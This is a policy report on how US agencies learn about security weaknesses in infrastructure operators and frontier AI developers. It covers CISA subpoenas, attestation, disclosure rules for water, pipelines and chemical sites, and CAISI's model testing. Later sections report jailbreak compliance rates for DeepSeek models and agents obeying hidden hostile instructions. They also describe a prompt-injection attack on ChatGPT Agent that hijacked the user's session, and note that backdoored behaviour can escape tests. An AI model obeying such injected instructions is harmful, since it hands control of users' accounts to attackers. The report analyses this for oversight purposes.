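An operator that learns of a flaw from a scan can leave it unrepaired. In June 2026, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to continue the scans and to repair the most dangerous flaws within three days, but ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* says the order applies only to those agencies. Figures from the telecommunications company Verizon, which CISA officials quote in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, suggest that repairs are getting slower. In 2025, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those known to be exploited, down from 38% the year before. Lagonsin's *CISA warns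 of persistent software flaws in exploits* (2026) reports that CISA's own review found infrastructure operators were repairing such flaws faster than in previous years, though still not within CISA's recommended times. Both findings can be true if infrastructure operators did better than the organisations Verizon studied.

### Identifying the owner of an exposed device

An agency can search for vulnerable equipment even if the operator never enrols. Shodan, a public search engine for devices connected to the internet, lets both defenders and attackers do this. But a search may reveal only a device's address, and the agency cannot warn the owner without knowing who it is.

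The owner's internet provider usually knows the name. American privacy law generally forbids providers to give customer information to the government without a legal order, so Congress gave CISA a narrow subpoena power. U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 116-242* supported the change partly because free search tools were making vulnerable industrial equipment easy for attackers to find. CISA's *Subpoena Process* sets out the steps:

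1. An analyst finds a vulnerable device that seems to belong to critical infrastructure but cannot tell who owns or operates it. The device must be of a type used in industry, science, commerce or government. Home computers and domestic routers do not count.
2. CISA assesses the risk and coordinates the subpoena with the Justice Department, which can enforce it in court.
3. CISA sends the subpoena to a company such as the internet provider. It can demand only the customer's name, address, type and length of service, and telephone number or other subscriber identifier.
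4. Within seven days of learning who the owner is, CISA notifies them of the subpoena and the flaw. The notice explains that any reply is voluntary.

The law compels the provider to name the owner but requires nothing of the owner. CISA's *Responding to Notice of a Subpoena* confirms that the owner does not have to fix the flaw. CISA may use the information it obtains only for cybersecurity purposes.

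CISA issued 47 of the 70 subpoenas it began preparing in 2021, according to CISA (2023). The next year it issued 122. CISA's *CY2022 Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Year in Review* (2023) gives the results for the 544 devices they covered:

| Result by the end of 2022 | Devices |
|---|---|
| CISA identified and notified an infrastructure owner | 374 |
| The device was a decoy, or its owner was outside critical infrastructure | 118 |
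| CISA had received no response to the subpoena | 52 |

About one in five devices was not the weak infrastructure it had appeared to be. Some of these were "honeypots", which defenders deliberately expose to attract and study attackers.

CISA also notified owners left over from the previous year, which brought the total to 177 owners and 423 devices. Of these owners, 109 (62%) did not respond, 59 acknowledged the notice, and 9 acknowledged some notices but not others. Later scans suggested that owners had dealt with 116 devices (27%). That figure is uncertain because CISA counted a device as apparently dealt with when it disappeared from Shodan, which could have happened for other reasons.

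Later figures are larger but less informative, because they don't show how many owners replied or how many devices they repaired. CISA says it "identified and drove mitigation of" more than 690 devices in 2023, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA’s 2023 Year in Review highlights efforts to safeguard critical infrastructure*. CISA's review for 2024 gives a figure of more than 1,200, but it is unclear whether this covers one year or every year since Congress granted the power.

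CISA's regional offices took over contacting owners in September 2022. CISA reported that owners responded much better in 2023, but gave no percentage. The administration's budget request for 2027 would cut $42 million from regional operations and remove 867 posts across the agency, leaving 2,865, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA had 2,341 employees in February 2026, so many of its posts were already empty. In *Testimony of Madhu Gottumukkala* (2026), CISA's acting director warned Congress that a funding lapse would leave 888 of them at work and delay security assessments. The agency's services could also change under a strategy released in October 2026, which gives it 60 days to start reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (2026).

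### Testing a product as an ordinary user

An agency can buy the same controller that a dam uses and test it in a laboratory. It may find a flaw that affects every customer, but it won't learn whether a particular dam's operator installed the controller safely.

CAISI has tested Chinese AI models in much the same way. The developer DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI can download and test them without the company's help. CAISI needs no legal basis beyond the licence, which lets anybody use the models.

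In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, the best-protected DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested whether agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, would follow hostile instructions hidden in a task. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to do so as the American ones.

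CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in spring 2026. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the security research group disclose.io, the cyber tests included 285 security puzzles. CAISI found V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model so far, but about eight months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. (A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps secret.)

Like other capability tests, these tests mainly help estimate the consequence term of the risk formula. They also show how well the model's built-in safeguards work. Since the weights are public, other researchers can repeat many of the tests, which is useful when one government evaluates a rival country's products.

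CAISI learns almost nothing about DeepSeek's own security from the tests. It cannot tell from a downloaded model who has access to the company's servers, how the company protects its customers' data, or whether it has a stronger, unreleased model. The security of an unreleased model matters more, since nobody needs to steal weights that are already public, but CAISI has no copy of such a model to examine. Testing may also miss behaviour deliberately hidden in a model during training if it appears only in situations the testers did not try.

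An agency can test a closed model through a paid account, but this tests the developer's whole service, including any filters around the model. The developer can see the questions, may recognise the tester, and can change the service quickly. Its terms of use may also forbid some tests.

### Attackers and past incidents

Governments can sometimes learn that an operator is vulnerable by watching its attackers. CISA warns organisations when it learns that criminals have entered their networks and may be about to lock their files for ransom. CISA says that by November 2024, two years after the programme began, it had sent 3,368 of these warnings, 2,131 of them that year.

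The agency learns from each of these warnings that somebody has already got past at least one of the operator's defences, which it cannot learn from a scan. According to Industrial Cyber, CISA credits a 2023 warning to a public transport operator with preventing a $350 million attack, though nobody can be certain what the attackers would have done.

The number of warnings depends on both how many operators are weak and how many attackers the government is watching. If warnings double, attacks may have doubled, or CISA may have found better sources. As with incident reports, an operator that receives no warnings is not necessarily well defended.

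The legal authority an agency needs depends on the source of its information. It can accept a tip from a security company without any special power, but it needs authority under intelligence or criminal law to intercept an attacker's messages. If the source is secret, the agency may be unable to tell the operator how it knows about the intrusion.

Past incidents at other companies can help an agency decide what to look for at a company that doesn't disclose its vulnerabilities. In 2023, CISA ran a pilot that searched for flaws known to have been used in ransomware attacks and warned the organisations that still had them. It sent more than 1,700 notices, including some to hospitals and water utilities. This approach works at least for equipment visible from the internet, but it works less well for rare attacks. For example, if no intelligence service is known to have stolen the weights of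 a leading AI model, the agency has no list of flaws used in such thefts.

### Reports from employees

Employees can describe weaknesses that no outsider could observe. For example, a guard might know that the cameras have been broken since March, and an engineer might know that managers rejected a request to replace old software.

Insiders can reveal that an operator's official statements are false. Two former senior members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team sued the university under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The US Justice Department joined the case in 2024. It alleged that a laboratory doing defence research had gone without antivirus software for years, and that the university had given the Defense Department a security score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment. The university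 denied wrongdoing and settled for $875,000 in 2025, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

The Defense Department already had the score. It needed someone from inside the university to explain what the score described.

An agency should treat an employee's report of a security fault as a lead to check. The employee may know one part of the system well and misunderstand the rest, or be unaware that another team has fixed the problem. Some employees have a grievance or hope for a reward, but their reports may still be accurate. A report is more useful if it contains details the agency can verify, such as the date of a rejected repair request, or if a second employee independently describes the same fault.

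A lack of reports from employees is only weak evidence that an operator's security is good. Employees may fear dismissal, have signed confidentiality agreements, or not know which agency to contact. Some laws now protect employees of AI developers who report problems, which can reduce the fear, but employees may still choose not to report. The agency also needs to know what it may lawfully accept, since an employee who copies internal documents may break a contract or the law.

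### Reading the data on site

An agency can send someone to read an assessment at the operator's office and leave the document there, so there is no central collection for a spy to steal or a journalist to request.

Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement, drawn up in the early 1970s, a state can ask inspectors to examine sensitive designs of nuclear facilities on its own premises instead of sending them. The designs must remain available there for further examination. This arrangement is part of a treaty that obliges the state to admit inspectors. A security agency without that kind of power would need the operator's consent.

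The inspector sees much more than a scan could reveal, but only what the operator provides, so the operator can still hide the worst pages. The inspector can reduce this risk by choosing which sites or tests to read about. The operator can also give the agency a digital fingerprint of each assessment on the day it is finished. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, which doesn't reveal the contents but changes if a single word is altered. The inspector can later use it to check that nobody has rewritten the document, but not that the original was honest.

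An inspector who reads the operator's documents and leaves them behind will still remember what was in them, so the operator may still want a limit on how the agency uses that information. The agency's analysts can't compare sites unless the inspector takes away at least a score.

### Attestation

With attestation, the agency receives only a signed statement that the operator meets certain security requirements. The operator can sign it, as Georgia Tech did, or an outside assessor can examine the evidence and sign. A contract, licence or law may require the statement, or an operator may volunteer it to reassure customers.

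How much the agency learns when an operator passes an assessment depends on how strict the assessor is. Suppose 40 of 100 operators are deficient and the assessor always passes the other 60. If the assessor also passes 20 of the deficient operators, a quarter of the operators that pass are deficient. If a stricter assessor passes only 5 of them, the share falls to one in 13.

- If the assessor catches 80% of the deficient operators, 68 pass and 8 of them are deficient (12%).
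- If the assessor catches 20%, 92 pass and 32 of them are deficient (35%).

Both assessors issue the same certificate, but the agency learns very little from the second assessor's pass beyond its existing knowledge that 40% of all operators were deficient.

Operators usually choose and pay their assessors, who may lose business if they are strict. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less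 likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

The security of a computer network is harder to measure twice than smoke from a chimney, so repeat checks might catch fewer bad security assessors. An agency could still copy all three changes without collecting vulnerability data itself.

A truthful attestation can also mislead. It may cover the company's office network but leave out the system that stores its model weights, or describe a system that has changed since the assessment. An agency therefore needs the assessment's scope, date and standard as well as the signed attestation. Even then, it learns whether the operator met the standard, but not which weaknesses remain.

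### Adding up encrypted data

Companies can also calculate a joint total without showing their figures to one another or to the government. Suppose three firms lost $4 million, $7 million and $1 million to cyberattacks last year. Each splits its loss into three random numbers that add up to the true figure, keeps one, and sends one to each of the others. In millions of dollars:

| | Held by firm A | Held by firm B | Held by firm C | True loss |
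|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's numbers | 9 | −3 | −2 | 4 |
| Firm B's numbers | 2 | 8 | −3 | 7 |
| Firm C's numbers | −6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **10** | **−3** | **12** |

Each firm announces only the total of the numbers it holds. The three totals are 5, 10 and −3, which add up to the true combined loss of $12 million. Firm A has seen a 2 from firm B, but that reveals nothing about B's loss, because B's other two numbers could be anything. (Real systems draw the numbers from a far larger range.)

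Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a system called SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) that achieves the same result with encryption. Each firm encrypts its figures on its own computer and holds one part of the key. A central server adds up the encrypted figures, which it cannot read, and the firms then combine their parts of the key to decrypt only the total.

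*SCRAM* (De Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) reports a pilot with six large companies. The first calculation showed how widely the group had adopted each of 171 security measures, so that each company could compare itself with the others. The second combined the losses from 49 security incidents with the measures that had failed in each. The largest losses were linked to failures in stopping malicious software, blocking unauthorised network connections, and managing logs of network activity.

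An agency could use results like these to learn which defences are worth promoting and roughly how much it costs when they fail. It could not use them to identify the company with the worst defences, because the system is designed to hide that. Six large companies that volunteered are too few to represent an industry, and pooling their data does not correct for selection bias.

The method also doesn't stop the total itself from revealing a company's losses. If firms A and B compare notes, they can subtract their own losses from the $12 million total and find that firm C lost $1 million. If the group publishes one total before a new member joins and another just afterwards, the difference can reveal the new member's losses. The firms therefore need a contract that sets a minimum group size and limits which totals they calculate. They don't need a disclosure law, and an agency can read the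 published results.

The encryption does not stop a firm from entering false data. If firm A enters 40 instead of 4, the total becomes 48, and nobody can see whose figure is wrong. The system could reject entries outside an agreed range, such as 0 to 20, without revealing them. This check would catch the 40, but not a false entry of 14.

Companies have some reason to report honestly, because they want an accurate benchmark and nobody can trace a bad figure to them. They would have less reason if a regulator planned to write stricter rules whenever the total was high, since every company would then gain from understating its losses. An outside assessor could check each company's entries against its accounts and insurance claims before they are encrypted, but the agency would again have to know how strict the assessor was.

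## What changes when disclosure becomes compulsory, or stops being so?

Since 2001, the US government has changed what operators in three sectors must disclose about their security. Water systems once had to send the government their vulnerability data but may now keep it to themselves. After an attack in May 2021, the government moved pipeline companies from voluntary guidelines to binding orders. Requirements for chemical sites lapsed in July 2023, when the law behind their security inspections expired.

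### Drinking water

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. According to WaterWorld's *EPA provides instructions for conducting 'vulnerability assessments'*, the Act required every community water system serving more than 3,300 people to send a vulnerability assessment to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water. The assessment had to cover pipes, physical barriers, treatment and distribution, computers, chemicals, and how staff ran the system. The Congressional Research Service (2004) puts EPA's grants to large systems for assessments and emergency plans at $51 million.

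About 400 large utilities had submitted assessments by the time EPA's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (EPA OIG), published *EPA Needs to Assess the Quality of Vulnerability Assessments* (2003). The auditors had interviewed utilities, contractors and security experts, and they suspected that many assessments concentrated on the wrong threats. Neither the act nor EPA had set a minimum level of attack for utilities to consider, so each utility chose its own. A contractor who had worked for many large systems said those systems focused on vandals, criminals and disgruntled employees. Another contractor had discouraged a utility from addressing terrorism, the threat that had prompted the act.

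The interviewees partly blamed the government for telling utilities little about terrorist threats. EPA replied that it had given utility managers detailed material on contamination and that most large utilities had used it. It had let each utility choose which threat to consider because the FBI said that the bureau's local offices had the most current intelligence. A law can compel an operator to assess its vulnerability, but the assessment will be poor if the operator does not know what kind of attack to expect.

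EPA OIG based its concerns on interviews, not on the assessments. EPA said that staff with top secret clearance had reviewed a sample, but that it could brief the auditors on the results only after the head of the agency had designated them under the act. A year later, in *EPA's Final Water Security Research and Technical Support Action Plan* (2004), EPA OIG concluded that access to the assessments might strengthen the agency's research plan. EPA had the assessments by then, but some people who could have used them had trouble getting access.

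*America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018* replaced this arrangement. Water systems must now consider natural hazards as well as attacks, and review their assessments at least every five years. They must certify to EPA that they have done this work, but they need not submit the assessment or anything in it, according to the Congressional Research Service. A state or local authority cannot demand a copy solely because a water system has to certify, according to the text reproduced by the Washington Military Department.

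EPA therefore no longer routinely sees which weaknesses a system found, or whether the assessment covered everything the law requires. In August 2019, EPA published suggested probabilities for various threats to help systems with their assessments. It put the chance of a cyberattack at 30% for a system's business computers and 10% for the computers that control the water. In February 2021, it raised both to 100%. By then the deadlines for large and medium-sized systems had passed, and those systems did not have to revise their assessments. EPA OIG's *The EPA Met 2018 Water Security Requirements but Needs to Improve Oversight* (2022) could not establish how much the lower figures had affected the assessments. Six of the ten systems the auditors interviewed had already rated the danger of a cyberattack as high. If EPA had received the assessments, it could have counted how many of the 1,166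 large and medium-sized systems had used the old figures, and asked those systems to review their assessments.

EPA can still see who has certified. Of 10,150 systems, 81% met the deadline for certifying their assessments, and the rest served 40 million people. All the large and medium-sized systems had certified by the end of 2021, but 1,029 small ones had not. EPA OIG found that small systems that missed the deadline averaged 7.8 violations of drinking water law from 2015 to 2021, compared with 6.0 for those that met it, and tended to serve poorer communities. A compulsory deadline gives the agency a list of everyone who should have answered, so it can at least study those who did not. DHS could not make a similar comparison for its voluntary surveys because it kept poor records of who had declined.

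The auditors could say much less about the quality of the assessments, because nobody in government had reviewed it. EPA knew that 8,177 systems had certified on time, but not how many of their assessments were adequate.

EPA could narrow that range. EPA OIG points out that an older section of the Safe Drinking Water Act gives the agency access to the assessments, and recommended that EPA review them. By reading 100 chosen at random, EPA could estimate the share that were adequate to within about 10 percentage points, without the refusals that bias a voluntary sample. EPA disagreed with the recommendation. E&E News' *EPA, watchdog clash over water cyberthreats* notes that the 2018 act does not authorise the agency to review systems' cyberdefences. Both statements about EPA's powers can be true, because reading an assessment is different from testing a network.

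EPA OIG later examined 1,062 water systems itself, using an algorithm to rank problems such as poor email security and known flaws. According to The Record's *Many US water systems exposed to 'high-risk' vulnerabilities, watchdog finds*, 97 of them (9%) had critical or high-risk weaknesses. All of the large and medium-sized systems had certified their assessments years earlier, so certification evidently does not mean that a system has fixed the weaknesses it found.

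The agency also cannot determine how much of the $3.8 billion allocated for drinking water in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 is going to projects that make systems more resilient, according to WaterWorld's *EPA OIG flags gaps in tracking drinking water security investments*. In May 2026, EPA OIG (2026) recommended that EPA adopt a method for tracking these projects. EPA agreed, but the auditors thought its plan met only part of the recommendation.

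### Pipelines

A 1998 presidential directive made regulation a last resort for protecting infrastructure, and later administrations built on that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of DHS, published voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipeline companies. TSA did not track how many companies adopted them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). It therefore could not say where companies remained vulnerable.

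In May 2021, ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline for a week. TSA responded with two security directives, using its power to issue emergency rules without the usual public consultation. Operators of critical pipelines had to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents and adopt specific defences. They also had 30 days to assess their vulnerabilities and report the results to TSA and CISA.

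TSA rewrote the directive on defences in July 2022. PubKGroup's *TSA Transitions To Results-Based Approach in Revised Pipeline Cybersecurity Directive* attributes the change to industry feedback. The first version told companies which measures to take, while the revision set the results they had to achieve and let them choose how. Each company had to submit a plan of its chosen measures for TSA's approval. Jason Christopher of Dragos, a company that secures industrial equipment, told SecurityWeek that a later update in the same style accommodated differences between companies' systems and let them use standards they already followed. His praise suggests that the industry had found the original too rigid. For example, a fixed deadline for software updates may suit an office computer, but a pipeline operator might have to stop pumping to meet it.

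The new approach makes an inspector's job harder, because judging whether an intruder in the billing system could reach the pumps takes more understanding of the network than checking whether a company installed an update on time. But that judgment is much closer to assessing vulnerability in RAND's sense, so TSA may have given up some certainty about compliance in return for more useful knowledge. The later update also requires companies to test at least two objectives of their incident response plans every year.

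In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*. It would cover about 293 operators, including 115 pipeline facilities and systems. The Congressional Research Service describes three main duties for the higher-risk ones:

- evaluate the whole company's cybersecurity every year and compare it with a target
- name the people responsible for security and set out the defences in a plan
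- schedule regular assessments by independent assessors and report on them annually

TSA would have to approve each company's programme and could impose civil penalties. It estimated the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years, an average of about $730,000 per operator per year, though bus companies would have to do little more than report incidents.

The rule was still not final in June 2026. The administration had ordered agencies to reduce regulatory burdens, which the Congressional Research Service thought could delay the rule and change its scope. TSA has kept its temporary directives in force by revising and extending them. GAO counts five directives for pipelines and railways, while the Congressional Research Service counts more than twenty, perhaps because it includes each new version.

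### How the chemical programme worked

Congress had given DHS similar powers over chemical sites years earlier. The department set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007, and CISA later took them over. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, describes how the programme worked:

1. The rules listed more than 300 dangerous chemicals. A site that held any of them above a set quantity had to tell the government.
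2. Officials decided which sites were high-risk, based mainly on the quantity and concentration of the chemicals. In 2023, about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities (7%) were in this group.
3. Each high-risk site submitted a vulnerability assessment and a security plan. The plan had to meet 18 performance standards in areas such as fencing, access control, background checks and computer security.
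4. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years to check that the site was following its plan. If it wasn't, CISA could order it to correct the problem.

The ranking was based mainly on the consequences of an attack, which the government could estimate from a list of chemicals. Officials then spent their time on the vulnerability of the sites where an attack would do the most harm. DHS's voluntary surveys had a similar aim, but the owners of important sites could decline them.

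The programme excluded some sites, including public water systems. A water system must consider its chemicals in the assessment required by the 2018 act, but EPA normally receives only the certificate.

CFATS legally required companies to describe their security to DHS, but at first the department could not keep up with reviewing their plans. C&EN's *Plant Security Gains Ground* reported in 2014 that DHS had not approved a single site's security plan by 2012, about five years after the programme began. New managers then approved more than 800 in 18 months.

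Once inspections began, they found some serious weaknesses. CISA officials told GAO about intrusion alarms that were incomplete or unmonitored, poor controls over mislabelled chemicals, and missing background checks. But CISA gave no figures for how common these were. When GAO wanted to analyse the old inspection data, it found that CISA no longer kept them in a readily accessible form or in a way that ensured their quality.

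In 2019, a DHS official told senators that only 4 of about 3,500 regulated sites had faced enforcement action for failing to comply, according to C&EN's *Senate debates antiterrorism bill for US chemical industry*. That might mean that most sites complied, or that inspectors preferred persuasion. The official said the department aimed to improve security, not to impose fines. At the same hearing, a GAO official said DHS still needed better ways to measure whether companies' security was adequate.

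### What officials lost in 2023

The law behind the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). After the law expired, CISA could no longer require sites to report their chemicals, carry out their security plans or admit inspectors, as the agency's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* explains. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reports that about 100 inspectors moved to voluntary work and could not even process reports that companies had sent in.

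Four months later, CISA estimated that 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals and that inspectors had missed hundreds of visits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*. The estimate of missed visits is easy to check, because 3,200 sites inspected every two years would have had about 530 visits in four months. Nobody can check the estimate of new facilities in the same way, because new sites no longer had to report. Without those reports, CISA could not tell which sites belonged on its list, and it had also lost the power to inspect them.

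Operators also lost information. Under CFATS, the government checked about 500,000 employees and visitors against its terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot see. DHS told GAO that this identified 13 people on the list, at a cost of about $500,000 a year. Being on the watchlist doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack, and DHS did not say what happened to the 13. Even so, CISA and all the industry representatives GAO interviewed considered the loss of these checks the most significant challenge since the programme ended. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer the checks on a voluntary basis. DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

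CISA still offers free help through a voluntary programme called ChemLock, but it has stopped most of the on-site assessments. Its active chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. It is hard to tell how much the end of compulsory disclosure has reduced the government's knowledge, because for part of the period CISA was also losing the staff who would have made a voluntary programme work. CISA has not assessed how the lapse affected security at chemical sites.

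Congress had not restored the programme by September 2026. Supporters in the House have tried to revive it through other bills. One attempt was an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to 3E, a company that advises on chemical regulation. Garbarino also proposed setting aside $70 million for the programme in a spending bill.

### The three sectors side by side

The table shows the position under each set of rules:

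| Sector and rules | What the agency receives | What it can verify | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, 2002 act | Vulnerability assessments | Whether an assessment covers the required subjects | Submission of the assessment |
| Water, 2018 act | A certificate | Who has certified, and the contents of any assessment EPA asks to see | Certification, through orders and civil penalties |
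| Pipelines, before May 2021 | Whatever companies volunteer | Very little, since TSA did not track who followed its guidelines | Nothing in the guidelines |
| Pipelines, directives since May 2021 | Incident reports, the results of vulnerability assessments and, since July 2022, security plans for approval | Whether companies follow the directives and their approved plans | The directives and the approved plans |
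| Pipelines, proposed rule | Incident reports and security programmes for approval | Programmes, with the help of independent assessors | The programme, through civil penalties or refusal of approval |
| Chemical sites, until July 2023 | Lists of chemicals, vulnerability assessments and security plans | Conditions on site | The security plan, through orders |
| Chemical sites, since July 2023 | Whatever owners volunteer | Whatever owners agree to show | Nothing under this programme |

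The chemical programme and the revised pipeline directives combined the operator's own account, an inspection to check it, and enforcement if something was wrong. The 2002 water act gave EPA detailed assessments but no routine way to check them against the actual waterworks.

### Paperwork

Critics of compulsion say it produces documents instead of knowledge. Their best example is the 2018 water act, because a water system can certify that it has completed an assessment that nobody outside the system will read. The first five years of the chemical programme also support their view.

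Rules can also overlap. A pipeline facility at a port might eventually have to report the same cyberattack under three sets of rules, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Coast Guard already requires a report "without delay", TSA's proposed rule would allow 24 hours, and CISA's proposed rule would allow 72. CISA's rule, which missed its legal deadline of October 2025, would cover about 316,000 organisations. But nobody has established how many operators would face all three sets of rules, so the overlap may affect only a few companies.

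The objection is weaker where inspectors visit. They can find weaknesses, such as an alarm that nobody monitors, that a company could easily leave out of a written assessment, perhaps without knowing about them. The main expense is staff. With 3,200 sites and a visit every two years, 100 inspectors would each have to make 16 visits a year. That is twice the number of voluntary surveys that each DHS adviser completed, though the two jobs were different. If a legislature compels disclosure but doesn't pay for anyone to check it, it will mostly get assessments that nobody has verified.

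Auditors wanted DHS to consider similar powers over dams. With even a minimal requirement for owners to certify that they had done an assessment, the department would have learned which owners had never done one.

### A collection worth stealing

The second objection is that a central collection of vulnerability data attracts spies and criminals. The chemical programme partly supports this. In June 2024, CISA told companies that an intruder had broken into the programme's online reporting system that January. CISA had found no evidence that the intruder took anything, but it could not rule out access to vulnerability assessments and security plans. The break-in happened six months after the law expired, when the government could no longer make companies update the data but still had to protect it.

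Tight security can keep information from people who need it. EPA restricted the water assessments so closely that its own auditor needed special permission to hear about them. Local emergency planners were also poorly informed about chemical sites, and fire crews are in more danger when they don't know what a plant stores. GAO found that 7 of 11 local planning agencies did not know there was a CFATS site in their area, according to C&EN.

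The 2018 water act leaves each assessment with the utility, which avoids creating a national collection. A thief who wanted all the assessments would have to break into thousands of networks, though some of those are probably easier to enter than EPA's. For most purposes, EPA does not need a complete set. It could learn how good the assessments are by reading a random sample at the utilities' offices, which would give a thief far less to steal.

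### Candour

The third objection is that people tell an inspector as little as they can. Industry representatives at the 2019 Senate hearing complained of excessive regulation and intrusive inspections. A company that feels this way might well answer the questions on the form and volunteer nothing else.

In interviews for GAO's 2026 study, however, representatives of the sector's coordinating council, three trade associations and six chemical companies said that close relationships with long-standing CISA contacts had let them discuss possible vulnerabilities candidly, without fear of sanctions. They said that trust had eroded when those contacts left in the staff cuts. Companies can therefore still be candid when inspections are compulsory, at least if the inspectors stay long enough to know the sites and rarely punish anyone. There had been only four enforcement actions among 3,500 sites,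 so a company that admitted to a broken alarm could reasonably expect to be asked to repair it rather than punished.

This is encouraging evidence, but there isn't much of it. The six companies had all agreed to meet GAO, and CISA had recommended some of them. Some of the frank conversations may also have taken place after July 2023, when CISA had no power to impose sanctions. The interviews cannot show what companies kept to themselves. Perhaps the best argument for compulsion is that inspectors who can walk round a site can find some of that on their own, so they depend less on the owner's candour.

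Companies also need to believe that the duty will last, because those that expect it to expire soon have a good reason to postpone spending on security. In 2014, when Congress was renewing CFATS a year at a time, a senior DHS official warned that uncertainty could encourage some companies to ignore their responsibilities, though she knew of none that had, according to C&EN.

The government's knowledge also goes out of date once the duty ends. In February 2025, a year and a half after the last compulsory reports, CISA completed a draft assessment of risks to the chemical sector that used CFATS data. As of May 2026, it had no date for publishing the draft, and its last documented assessment of the sector was from 2015.

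## What do governments learn from voluntary agreements with frontier AI developers?

Apart from what a few new laws require, the US government learns about unreleased AI models mainly through voluntary agreements with their developers. Five large developers have made such agreements since 2024. Officials can see what the models can do and, to some extent, how well the built-in safeguards work, but they learn much less about whether a spy could copy the model weights.

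### CAISI's agreements

CAISI signed the first two agreements in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. In return, the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

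On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does not explain which terms changed, but it describes the access in more detail than the 2024 announcement did:

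- CAISI tests models before release, and can assess them again afterwards.
- Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.
- Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through a group of government experts called the TRAINS Taskforce.
- The agreements allow testing in classified settings.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. This figure has the same gap as DHS's count of security surveys. It measures how often developers agreed to a test, but not how many powerful models they did not submit.

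CAISI does not regulate the companies it tests, and the U.S. Department of Commerce has also given it the job of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. This probably makes developers more willing to give CAISI access, but it also makes CAISI partly their advocate.

The department later removed its web page about the May agreements. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, the link first produced an error message and then led to CAISI's website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions about why the page was removed.

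### Testing with and without safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block them. If a tester asks the ordinary version of a model to break into a computer and it does not, the tester cannot always tell whether it lacked the skill or refused. Testing a version without safeguards helps the tester tell which.

Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks without its safeguards and 5 with them. A criminal with a normal account can get help with about 5. Someone who steals the weights can probably remove the safeguards and get help with all 60, so estimates of the consequences of a theft should use the higher figure.

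Testers sometimes find flaws in a company's product as well. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them with hidden instructions to the agent could have controlled that computer during the session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

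This is vulnerability data in the strict sense. The success rate gives a rough value for the middle term of RAND's formula, at least for that one attack before the repair. But CAISI attacked a product it could reach as a user, so it did not have to test the network where OpenAI stores its weights or find out which employees can copy them.

### The UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent, because it has no legal power to demand a model. Developers can still give it extensive access. According to OpenAI, the institute's testers examined its safeguards against biological misuse using unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, models with some of the guardrails removed, and internal details of the company's policies. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

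Testers with this much help know more than most attackers would, so an outsider might not be able to repeat their successful attacks. For the same reason, if these testers fail to get past a safeguard, that is better evidence that it works than a failure by someone who had to guess how it was built.

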